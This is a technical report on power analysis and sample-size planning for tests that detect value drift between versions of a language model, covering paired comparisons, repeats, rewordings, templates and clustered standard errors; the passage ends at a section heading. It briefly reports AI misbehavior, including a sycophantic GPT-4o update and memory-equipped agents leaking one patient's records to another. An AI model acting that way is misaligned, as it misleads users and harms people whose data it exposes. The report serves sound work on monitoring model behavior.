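# Power analysis and sample-size planning for detecting value drift in language models

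## What value drift is and what it takes to detect it

Value drift is a change in the values that a language model's answers express, between two versions of the model or two dates. A model that used to urge people to keep some savings in reserve may, after an update, more often encourage them to bet on a single stock. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for such shifts during training, but they can also happen after release. Researchers use power analysis before collecting data to work out how much data a test needs to detect a change of a given size. For value drift, the data are the model's answers, so researchers must decide how many questions to ask, in how many phrasings, and how many times each.

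Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, complains that most work on drift gives single summary rates without the error analysis needed to interpret them. Without that analysis, a reader cannot tell whether a change in the rate comes from the model or from measurement error, or, if the rate did not change, how large a change the test could have missed.

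### How a model's values can change

The most common cause is an update by the provider. Developers call a hosted model by name, and the provider can replace the model behind that name. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions behind the unchanged name "chat-latest" on August 6, October 7 and November 24, with a notice that more will follow regularly. Such updates can change a model's behavior as well as its abilities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more eager to please, although the company's tests before launch had generally looked good. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) documents a reversal in ChatGPT-5's behavior within two months.

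Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, is another route to value drift. Companies fine-tune models for customer service or legal research. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites evidence that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety behavior. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same small Llama 3 model on two popular datasets, neither designed to teach a view on immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the model's average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed neutrality and raised support for immigration by 0.15.

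Many organizations fine-tune a model repeatedly, which is called continual learning. Each round can undo part of an earlier one, and the order matters. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a two-round experiment in which safety declined more when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

A model's behavior can change even when its parameters don't. Some assistants store notes from earlier jobs and consult them later. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Remembering More, Risking More* that such agents committed more violations attributable to memory as routine, harmless notes accumulated. In one of their examples, an office assistant copies one patient's records into a reply to another patient. These are safety and privacy failures, not answers to value questions, so treating them as evidence of value drift is an inference.

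An experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues also shows the main reason for keeping the questions fixed. They had an email agent process 1,867 messages from one Enron employee's mailbox, covering the twenty months in which the energy company slid toward collapse. Violations increased over time both for the agent with memory and for one without it, because the messages had grown more sensitive. The researchers therefore froze copies of the memory at different stages and ran the same test inputs on each copy.

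### The test and its vocabulary

To test for value drift, a researcher gives the earlier and later versions of a model the same battery, a set of questions about a single value, then scores the answers and subtracts one version's mean score from the other's. The battery contains n items, each a distinct question or scenario. An item on financial caution might be "A friend wants to put all her savings into one company. What should she do?" The researcher can phrase each item in V ways, called wordings, and put each wording to each version K times. Each of those K answers is called a repeat.

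Bhatia and colleagues' procedure fits this description. They took 50 questions on each of 11 topics, 550 in total, and collected five answers to every question at each stage of training they examined. GPT-4o served as the judge (a model that scores another model's answers) and estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities over the five answers, then over the 50 questions, and measured drift as the difference between two stages. In the notation above, each topic had n = 50, V = 1 and K = 5.

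Repeats matter because a language model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so two answers to the same wording can differ. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but evaluators can't always change it. For example, GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's changelog.

### Four points on fifty items

In an invented example, a battery on financial caution has 50 items, each with one wording, and an evaluator collects two answers per item from the March and June versions of a model. The judge scores a cautious answer 1 and any other answer 0. The March version answers cautiously 85 times out of 100 and the June version 81 times, so the mean score falls by four percentage points.

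Now suppose the model did not change between March and June, and that in both months it had an 83% chance of answering cautiously on every item. Its monthly score would still vary by chance. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/N) for a share p of N independent yes-or-no answers. With p = 0.83 and N = 100, this is 3.8 points for each month. Because variances add, the standard error of the difference between the two months is √(3.8² + 3.8²), or about 5.3 points. An unchanged model would show a gap of four points or more, in either direction, in roughly half of such comparisons.

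The evaluator would be just as wrong to conclude that the model stayed the same. The 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 6, so the data are compatible with no change, a modest gain in caution, or a serious loss of it.

### False alarms, misses and the factor 2.8

A test can give a false alarm by declaring a shift in a model that has not changed (a Type I error), or it can miss a real shift (a Type II error). Power is the probability that the test detects a real shift of a given size, so a test with 80% power misses one such shift in five. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest shift that a design detects with a given power. According to J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for economists who run field trials, researchers usually accept a 5% false alarm rate and aim for 80% power.

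Those two conventions fix the minimum detectable effect at 2.8 standard errors, in two steps:

1. If the model has not changed, the measured difference scatters around zero in a bell curve. Only 5% of the curve lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, counting both sides, so the test declares a shift only beyond that threshold.
2. If the model has changed, the measured difference scatters around the true shift instead. A true shift of exactly 1.96 standard errors would land beyond the threshold only half the time. To get 80% of the curve past the threshold, its center must sit another 0.84 standard errors out.

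The sum is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. For the invented case, with its standard error of 5.3 points, the arithmetic gives the following:

| True shift, in standard errors | True shift, in points | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 12% |
| 1.96 | 10 | 50% |
| 2.80 | 15 | 80% |
| 3.24 | 17 | 90% |
| 3.60 | 19 | 95% |

The March and June test can reliably find a shift of 15 points. If caution had fallen by four points, the test would have missed it about seven times in eight. Whether 80% power is enough depends on how harmful a miss would be. Kaplan notes that a monitor who fears passing an unsafe model more than raising a false alarm would choose higher power, and the minimum detectable effect then grows by a factor of 1.16 for 90% power or 1.29 for 95%.

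The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent answers, so collecting four times as many halves it. The minimum detectable effect is a fixed multiple of the standard error, so it halves too. In the invented example, collecting 400 answers per version instead of 100 would lower the minimum detectable shift from 15 points to about 7.5. Detecting a shift of four points would take about 1,400 answers per version.

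### A fixed battery or a population of items

The evaluator could get those 1,400 answers by giving each version the same 50 items 28 times, or by writing 1,350 more items and using each of the 1,400 once. Both designs take the same number of model calls, but they support very different conclusions. Every sample size in the rest of this report depends on which design the evaluator chooses.

If the evaluator wants to know whether the model changed on these particular 50 items, the only obstacle is the sampling variance (σ²), which is how much one model's answers to the same wording vary from repeat to repeat. Averaging over enough repeats removes almost all of its effect. If the evaluator instead wants to know whether the model became less cautious about money, the 50 items are a sample of all the questions on financial caution that someone might have written, and a different 50 might have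 given a different result. Miller bases his whole treatment on this second view and imagines the questions as a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population.

Suppose the evaluator in the invented case collects enough repeats to remove all answer-to-answer noise, and finds that the chance of a cautious answer fell by 20 percentage points on 27 items, rose by 20 on 17 and did not change on 6. The average change is a fall of 4 points. The model has certainly drifted on this battery, but this is weak evidence of drift in financial caution in general, because the true change varies widely from item to item (the item variance of the shift, ω², is large). The changes have a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the standard error is 18/√50, or about 2.6 points. The interval for the wider population of items runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 1. Narrowing it requires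 new items, because the repeats have already removed the answer-to-answer noise.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) named the two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The report applies this distinction to 22 leading models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, shows wider confidence intervals for generalized accuracy on a set of hard science questions, and notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

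The benchmarks in that report test knowledge and reasoning, with right and wrong answers. The distinction between the two kinds of noise doesn't depend on having right answers, so it also applies to value questions. Researchers still have to measure the size of each kind of noise on value batteries, because the report's measurements do not carry over.

Two sets of questions with the same average can differ a great deal in how much answers vary within and between questions. In an example from NIST, models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On word problems about small tables of data, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On formal logic problems, the pattern was reversed. The invented case would change in the same way if the model always answered 40 of the items cautiously and had a 15% chance of doing so on each of the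 other 10. Its average would still be 83%, but the standard error of the difference on the fixed battery would drop from 5.3 points to 2.3. A reader cannot tell which situation holds from two published averages, which is one reason to collect and report repeats.

An evaluator can measure answer-to-answer noise directly with a null test, which compares two independent sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise. Kaplan makes null tests a routine part of his method. However, a null test can't measure item variance, because an unchanged model has no uneven shifts across items. Measuring item variance requires comparing versions that really differ.

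The fixed battery is the right target for a company with a list of requests that its model must always refuse. It also suffices for anyone who only wants to know whether a provider has altered the model behind a name, since a shift beyond answer-to-answer noise on any items, with the settings held constant, is evidence that something in the system changed. But a claim that a model has become less cautious, or more supportive of immigration, is about more than the items tested, so it needs the wider interval. Kaplan computes his intervals by redrawing whole items at random, which counts the choice of items as part of the noise. The sample-size formula in the next section also includes this source of noise.

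The wider interval has its own weakness, because the items are seldom a random sample of anything. Bhatia and colleagues came fairly close by drawing their 550 questions from a much larger pool written by people in 75 countries. An author who invents 50 scenarios is sampling from his or her own imagination, and adding a thousand similar ones would make the estimate more precise but not more representative. For one of their test sets, Al-Tawaha and colleagues deliberately kept only inputs on which at least one agent had failed in a pilot run. They state that the resulting rates hold for those inputs and do not estimate how often agents in service would fail.

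## Theory: how many questions and how many answers per question

An evaluator planning a drift test must choose n, the number of items, and K, the number of answers each model version gives per item. Miller derived a formula for the n required at a given K. Its inputs are the smallest shift worth detecting (δ), the sampling variance (σ²) and the item variance of the shift (ω²). Miller wrote it for capability tests, but the algebra works for any numerical score.

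### Deriving the formula

The derivation takes five steps. Call the earlier version A and the later version B.

1. **Split each score.** Miller writes the score on an item as s = x + ε. The item mean x is the average score the version would get on that item over endless repeats, and ε is the random remainder. If version A recommends caution about the friend's savings 80% of the time, x is 0.8. A cautious answer scores 1, so ε is 0.2, and an incautious answer scores 0, so ε is −0.8.
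2. **Add up the variance.** By the law of total variance, the variance of one score on a randomly drawn item is Var(x) + σ², where σ² is the variance of ε averaged over items. Averaging K repeats divides σ² by K and leaves Var(x) alone.
3. **Subtract item by item.** The true shift on an item is x_B − x_A. Its variance across items is ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B). The random remainders of the two versions are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the measured difference on one item is ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B.
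4. **Average over items.** The mean of n independent differences has a standard error of √((ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/n).
5. **Apply the 2.8 rule.** A test with 80% power at a two-sided 5% level needs δ to equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

The squared factor is 7.85 before rounding. If the battery already exists and n is fixed, the same equation gives the minimum detectable effect:

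δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n)

In the invented battery on financial caution, every item has an 83% chance of a cautious answer, so σ² = 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14. If the true shift varies across items with a standard deviation of 18 points, then ω² = 0.18², or about 0.032. Detecting a four-point shift with one answer per item from each version then takes 7.85 × (0.032 + 0.14 + 0.14)/0.04², or 1,531 items. If the goal is instead to detect a shift on the fixed battery of 50 items, ω² drops out, and the formula gives the 28 repeats per item mentioned earlier.

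*Beyond the Singular* (2025), a paper on the value of repeated answers, shows that σ² = p(1 − p) − Var(x) for yes-or-no scores, where p is the mean score. The mean therefore fixes the total variance of a single answer, but an evaluator doesn't know in advance how that total divides between items and answers.

The item variance ω² is harder to guess, because it depends on how the update affected the model. If an update lowers caution by four points on every item, ω² = 0. If the whole change falls on a fraction f of the items, and those items all move equally in the same direction, ω² is δ²(1/f − 1). With no answer noise, the formula then reduces to n = 7.85 × (1/f − 1), which does not depend on δ. A narrow change in values therefore takes many items to detect, about 71 if it is confined to one item in ten and about 385 if it is confined to one in fifty. These counts are rough, because the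 bell-curve approximation is poor when only a handful of items move.

The derivation assumes that items are drawn independently. Ten questions about the same investment scam provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The next section covers clustered standard errors, which correct for this dependence.

### Why both versions should answer the same items

Some items, such as a question about betting a retirement fund on a single stock, draw a cautious answer from almost any model, while others rarely do. In an unpaired comparison, the two versions answer different items, so the June version could look less cautious only because its items tend to draw riskier answers. Both variances, Var(x_A) and Var(x_B), then count in full toward the noise. In a paired comparison, both versions answer the same items, and whatever they have in common on an item cancels when one score is subtracted from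 the other. The covariance term in ω² measures how much cancels.

When the two versions' item means have equal variance and correlation r, ω² equals 2Var(x)(1 − r). A correlation of 0.5 removes half of the item noise, and 0.9 removes nine tenths.

An evaluator who gives both versions the same battery gets the benefit of pairing only by computing the standard error from the item-by-item differences. Combining two separate standard errors, as √(SE²_A + SE²_B), ignores the correlation between the versions' scores. For readers who have only the two standard errors and that correlation, Miller gives an equivalent formula: √(SE²_A + SE²_B − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

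Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests. If the two models' standard errors are equal, pairing would cut the variance of the estimated difference between their mean scores by 30 to 70%. Two versions of one model probably agree more closely than two rival models, but these figures come from capability tests and do not establish that this holds for value questions.

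Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the paired and unpaired sample-size formulas on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired formula required fewer items for every pair, by a median factor of 2.15 and a range of 1.33 to 5.39. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is the paired one derived above. Kotawala also repeatedly redrew items from three of the real comparisons and found that sample sizes calculated with the paired formula gave power within three percentage points of the intended 80%.

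Standard power calculators make it easy to miscalculate how many items a paired test needs. Many return the number of items per group for an unpaired test, which a user may convert to a paired design by multiplying by one minus the correlation. When Kotawala tried this for scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, three of five tools and formulas, including the widely used G*Power, led to 515 items instead of the correct 1,028. The shortcut includes the variance of only one model's scores, but the difference between two models' scores has variance from both. An evaluator who made this mistake would use half the necessary items and have a roughly even chance of missing the shift.

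### Miller's worked example, corrected

Miller illustrates the formula with two fictional models whose item means are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's item means have a variance of 1/12, so their covariance is half that, 1/24. The unpaired variance is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. Pairing subtracts twice the covariance, or 1/12, leaving ω² = 1/12.

The paper prints 1/9. It describes pairing as removing a third of the variance, when under these premises pairing removes half. The slip carries through to the results:

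| Quantity | Printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Item variance of the difference (ω²) | 1/9 | 1/12 |
| Items needed to detect 3 points, with no answer noise | 969 | 727 |
| Detectable effect with 198 items and 1 repeat | 13.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Detectable effect with 198 items and 10 repeats | 7.5 points | 6.8 points |

A February 2026 copy of the public listing for Miller's paper shows only the original November 2024 version, so no correction had appeared there by then. The error does not affect the formula. It is also on the safe side, because anyone who relied on the printed figure would have collected a third more items than necessary.

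Miller concludes from the figure of 969 that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions. The corrected figure supports a smaller number, but only if the evaluator has eliminated answer noise. With yes-or-no scores, the same premises give σ² = 1/6 for each model. Detecting a three-point difference then requires 3,634 questions with one answer per question, or 1,018 with ten. So 1,000 questions is about right for this example if each model answers every question ten times.

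### When repeats stop helping

Miller notes that once σ²/K is small compared with the item variance, collecting more answers per question hardly changes the standard error. In a drift test, both versions contribute answer noise, so if they are equally noisy, 2σ²/K is the term to compare with ω². Under Miller's assumptions with 198 items, the detectable effect falls from 12.9 points with one answer per question to 10.0 with two, 8.1 with four and 6.8 with ten. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 5.7 points.

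The formula also gives a rule for when to stop adding repeats. With about 9.5 × σ²/ω² repeats per question, the minimum detectable effect is within 10% of what unlimited repeats would achieve. That is 19 repeats in Miller's example and about 42 in the financial-caution example, where the answers are noisy relative to how much the shift varies across questions.

Advice against repeats often comes from studies of single scores, where repeats help less than in paired comparisons. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and estimated that unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%. The item variance of a single score includes all the variation in difficulty, from problems a model always solves to problems it never solves. A paired comparison removes the variation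 that the two versions share, so answer noise makes up more of the remaining variance. Under Miller's assumptions, unlimited repeats would cut the standard error of one model's score by 42% and that of the paired difference by 55%. If the two versions correlated at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cut for the paired difference would be 78%.

Pairing needs repeats for the same reason. With one yes-or-no answer per item, Miller's two models show a correlation of only 1/6 between their scores, although their item means correlate at 0.5, because answer noise dilutes the agreement. Pairing then removes a sixth of the variance, compared with half when there is no answer noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, with models that score around 50%:

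| Analysis | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over repeats | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over repeats | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold by about a quarter, and the two together lower it by well over half. These thresholds are 1.96 standard errors, so a difference would have to be about 1.4 times the threshold to be detectable with 80% power. Wang expects even larger gains when comparing closely related models. In one comparison of two training runs from the same starting point, the item noise was about a sixth of the answer noise. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and Wang states that the findings may not hold for other kinds of tests.

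Repeated answers also have a limited benefit when only one version can still be sampled. Suppose an evaluator collected one answer per item from the March version before the provider retired it. K_A stays at 1, and σ²_A remains in the formula however many times the June version answers. In Miller's example with 198 items, unlimited repeats from the later version alone would lower the detectable effect from 12.9 points to 10.0, the same as two repeats from each version. Collecting many answers from a version before it is retired is therefore more useful than collecting extra answers from its successor.

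### The cheapest number of repeats

Adding items always helps, but someone has to write and check them. Let c_i be the cost of a new item and c_s the cost of one answer, including the judge's fee for scoring it. With K repeats from each of two equally noisy versions, one item costs c_i + 2Kc_s in total and contributes a variance of ω² + 2σ²/K. The number of items needed for a given δ is proportional to that variance, so the cost of the whole study is proportional to the product:

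(ω² + 2σ²/K) × (c_i + 2Kc_s)

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on K. One is 2Kω²c_s, which grows with every repeat, and the other is 2σ²c_i/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and that happens at:

K = √(σ²c_i / (ω²c_s))

with a minimum of 1, since every item needs at least one answer. If one version gives noisier answers than the other, each version's own σ² goes into the formula and the noisier version gets more repeats. Zhou and colleagues reached the same expression for a single model's score, with the variance of item difficulty in place of ω².

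For the financial-caution battery and a four-point shift, the choices look like this:

| Repeats per version (K) | Items needed | Answers in total | Total cost if one item costs as much as 25 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,531 | 3,062 | 41,337 |
| 2 | 844 | 3,376 | 24,476 |
| 5 | 432 | 4,320 | 15,120 |
| 10 | 295 | 5,900 | 13,275 |
| 20 | 226 | 9,040 | 14,690 |

The formula gives K = √(0.14 × 25/0.032), or about 10, where the last column is lowest. The total cost is fairly flat near this minimum. Five repeats cost 14% more than ten, and twenty cost 11% more, so an evaluator with only rough estimates of σ², ω² and the price of an item can still come close to the best design. Zhou and colleagues also found a flat cost curve, especially above the best number of repeats. If problems were a tenth of the assumed price, their five runs per problem would make the interval only 9% wider than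 the best choice would.

If items are free, the formula gives K = 0, but each item needs at least one answer, so one answer per item is best. This matches the table, where the design with one answer per item needs the fewest total answers. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) proves the same rule for a different statistic. With T answers in total and M answers per prompt, the variance of that statistic is (M × between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance)/T, which is lowest at M = 1.

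*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested how much error results from ignoring the rule on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used variance estimates to decide whether to add questions, phrasings or repeats. Asking each question once worked until the questions ran out, and then the error stopped falling. MMLU produces a single score from a great many ready-made questions, which is close to the worst case for repeats.

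Value batteries fall at both ends of this range. Bhatia and colleagues had a large existing pool and used 50 questions per topic, with five answers each. If the pool held enough questions on every topic, 250 questions with one answer each would have used the same number of model calls and given a smaller standard error for the topic as a whole. A team that pays specialists to write and review medical dilemmas has a high c_i and should repeat each dilemma many times.

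The number of repeats can also vary by question. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed budget between covering new tasks and repeating selected ones, and use disagreements between runs of the same task to bound the error. On a coding benchmark with 1,100 answers per model configuration, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. They designed the method to estimate a single score, so its benefit for estimating differences between versions is untested.

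Even an evaluator with unlimited free items has a reason to collect some repeats. With K = 1, the differences between items contain both true variation in the shift and answer noise, and the evaluator cannot separate the two. With two or more repeats, the evaluator can estimate σ² from the disagreement among answers to the same item, then subtract σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B from the variance of the measured differences to get ω². Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs for this. They note that the estimate can be negative when the true item variance is near zero. None of theirs were, but a negative estimate is more likely when comparing two nearly identical versions of a model, because ω² is small. A negative estimate means that the pilot was too small to distinguish ω² from zero, and planning with ω² = 0 would be overconfident.

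### Token probabilities in place of repeats

For some formats the evaluator can skip repeats. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before one is picked at random. If an item asks for a single letter, with A for the cautious option and B for the risky one, the probability of the token "A" is the item mean x that repeated sampling would converge on. Miller recommends using this probability as the score wherever possible, because it sets σ² to zero with one call.

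In Miller's example, scoring with token probabilities instead of one sampled answer reduces the variance of a single model's score by two thirds. In the paired comparison, it reduces the variance per item by 80%, from 5/12 to 1/12. The method also works on a five-point agreement scale, where the score is the average of the five points weighted by their probabilities.

Token probabilities don't work when a model reasons step by step before it answers, because the final letter then depends on the reasoning that came before it. In that case, Anthropic recommends sampling several answers to each question. Using token probabilities also requires the provider to make them available. Another limitation for studying value drift is that the method measures only forced choices. An update might change the advice a model writes to a worried friend without changing which of two options it picks, and a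 forced-choice test would miss that.

In Bhatia and colleagues' study, by contrast, each of the judge's probabilities describes a single written answer. The same model could have expressed a different view in another answer, so the study still needed repeated answers to each question.

### Why a lower temperature is no cure

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to eliminate σ². At that setting, a model picks its most likely token nearly every time, so its answers to a wording stop varying, but the item means can vary more. Suppose a model's item means on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the normal temperature. Their variance is 1/12, and the sampling variance is 1/6. At zero temperature, every item mean above one half becomes 1 and every item mean below becomes 0. The sampling variance vanishes, but the variance of the item means rises to 1/4.

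The total variance is 1/4 at both settings because the scores are yes-or-no and their mean is unchanged, so a single answer per item is no more precise than before. Repeats can no longer improve the precision, whereas at the normal temperature they could have brought the variance down to 1/12. Wang observed a similar shift in real comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

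Lowering the temperature can also change the mean score. In Miller's second example, the item means are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, and lowering the temperature to zero raises the average score from 67% to 75% and increases the variance of the item means about fivefold.

Setting the temperature to zero rounds the chance of each answer to 0 or 1, which is especially harmful in a drift test because it can hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. Suppose an update lowers the chance of a cautious answer on one item from 95% to 55%. At zero temperature both versions answer cautiously, so the test misses the 40-point drop. If the chance on another item falls from 51% to 49%, the score drops from 1 to 0. Fixing the random seed avoids the rounding, but Wang warns that it reproduces answers only on exactly the same model, so it cannot cancel the noise between two versions. Miller advises against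 lowering the temperature unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at the lower setting.

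## Theory: rewordings, related questions and other sources of correlated answers

The sample-size formula uses the number of independent items, which is often smaller than the number of prompts in a battery. Suppose an evaluator writes 50 scenarios about money and phrases each in six ways, for 300 prompts. "A friend wants to put all her savings into one company. What should she do?" might become "My friend is about to invest everything she has in a single firm. Any advice?" An update that made the model more tolerant of single-stock bets would probably lead to bolder answers to all six phrasings, while an update that changed only its mortgage advice would affect none of them. Answers to six phrasings of one scenario are therefore weaker evidence about financial caution in general than answers to six different scenarios.

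Kaplan used 30 questions with six paraphrases each in two of his batteries, and he treats each battery as 30 independent observations, not 180.

### Clustered standard errors and the design effect

A clustered standard error treats all the answers in a group as related evidence. Miller gives a version for paired comparisons. Let d be the later version's score minus the earlier version's on one prompt, and let d̄ be the mean of d over all N prompts. Then:

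SE = (1/N) × √(sum over groups of (sum of d − d̄ within the group)²)

The formula accounts for correlation by adding the deviations within a group before squaring them. If the shift on each of an item's six wordings is 10 points above average, the deviations sum to 60 and the item contributes 60², or 3,600. Treating the wordings as independent would give 6 × 10², or 600. If three wordings were 10 points above average and three were 10 below, the deviations would cancel and the item would contribute nothing. When every item has the same number of wordings, the formula is equivalent to averaging the shifts across each item's wordings and treating that average as a single observation.

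A group can be wider than one item. Ten questions about the same investment scam belong in one group, together with all their rewordings.

An evaluator who is still planning a study has no differences to put into this formula, but can use the design effect, the factor by which correlation within groups multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between the differences on two prompts in the same group. Six wordings with a correlation of 0.4 give 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3, so the variance triples and the 300 prompts give only as much information as 100 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored this would use a standard error too small by a factor of 1.73, and would report a shift in about a quarter of the comparisons where the true average shift is zero. Each added paraphrase helps less than the one before, and at this correlation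 one item can never give more information than 1/0.4, or 2.5, independent prompts.

Miller compared clustered standard errors with naive ones, which treat every question as independent, on three capability tests. The last column squares the ratio to get the design effect:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
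| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

DROP asks about 16 questions per reading passage, and RACE-H asks three. MGSM is closer to a battery of rewordings, because each of its 250 math problems appears in ten languages. Its design effect implies a correlation of about 0.28. These ratios are for single scores. They could be smaller for paired differences, because pairing removes the part of a passage's difficulty that both model versions share. They also aren't direct evidence about value questions.

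### Wordings in the sample-size formula

Suppose each item has V wordings, written separately for that item, and each version answers every wording K times. The true shift varies between items (ω²) and between wordings of the same item (γ²), and each answer adds sampling variance (σ²). If both versions are equally noisy, the variance of the estimated mean shift is:

variance = [ω² + γ²/V + 2σ²/(VK)] / n

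The noise from each source shrinks as the number of independent draws from it grows. A battery has n items and nV wordings, and yields nVK answers from each version. To find the number of items, the evaluator multiplies the bracket by 7.85 and divides by δ², as before.

The formula also gives the correlation ρ used in the design effect. Two wordings of one item share only the item's shift, so ρ = ω²/(ω² + γ² + 2σ²/K). More repeats (a larger K) raise ρ because they reduce noise that the wordings don't share. A design effect measured with one repeat per wording is therefore too low for a study that uses ten. Kaplan's comparisons gave design effects between 0.9 and 3.0.

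With only one wording per item, an evaluator can't separate ω² from γ². In the financial-caution example, the combined variance was 0.032. Suppose that 0.010 of this comes from wording, and that the evaluator can afford ten answers per item from each version. Detecting a four-point shift then takes the following numbers of items:

| Wordings (V) | Repeats per wording (K) | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
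| 1 | 10 | 295 |
| 2 | 5 | 270 |
| 5 | 2 | 256 |
| 10 | 1 | 251 |

For a fixed number of answers, new wordings always do at least as well as repeats of the same wording, because they average out the wording noise as well as the answer noise. The gain is small here because wording accounts for little of the noise. A pilot still needs some repeats to separate γ² from σ².

Wordings cost little when a language model drafts them. Kaplan had a model write his paraphrases from a checklist and reviewed each one before use. If wordings are free, the cost rule from the previous section, with σ² + γ²/2 in place of σ², gives the best number of wordings, each answered once. In this example, the best number is about 13 when an item costs as much as 25 answers.

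Messing requires paraphrases to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method constant. In his MMLU experiment, one prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. He excluded that prompt. Counting the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70%.

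### Templates shared by every item

Some evaluators write a few templates and insert every item into each one. One template might begin "You are a financial adviser", and another might end "Answer in one sentence." Suppose the update makes the model bolder when it has to be brief. That change affects every item in the second template at once, so adding items can't average it out. If τ² is the variance of the shift between templates, the formula gains a term:

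variance = [ω² + γ²/V + 2σ²/(VK)] / n + τ²/V

The last term does not contain n. If the shift varies between templates with a standard deviation of 3 points, a test with one template has a standard error of at least 3 points and can't reliably detect a shift smaller than 8.4 points, however many items it has. Detecting a four-point shift takes at least five templates. With five, the evaluator still needs about 2,200 items with two repeats per template, because variation between templates accounts for nearly all the permissible variance. With ten templates and one repeat, about 450 items are enough.

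Clustering by item does not capture this noise, because every item appears in the same templates. Messing showed the consequences using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. He scored the comparisons with three judges and five prompts, and treated the overall average as the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one combination of judge and prompt.

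Psychologists face the same problem when they show participants a set of stimuli, such as photographs or short stories. Westfall, Kenny and Judd explain in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (2014) that conventional power analysis fails for such studies because it doesn't treat the stimuli as a source of random variation. If the stimuli stay the same, adding participants raises power only to a maximum that may be well below 100%. In the example with one template, the power to detect a four-point shift cannot exceed about 27%. Westfall, Judd and Kenny argue in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015) that a replication should use new stimuli, and often more of them. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who wants to confirm reported value drift should write new items and templates.

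Writing the wordings separately for each item avoids most of this problem, because their quirks then differ from item to item. But any feature shared by every item, such as a forced choice between A and B, acts as a single template.

### Estimating each source of noise from a pilot

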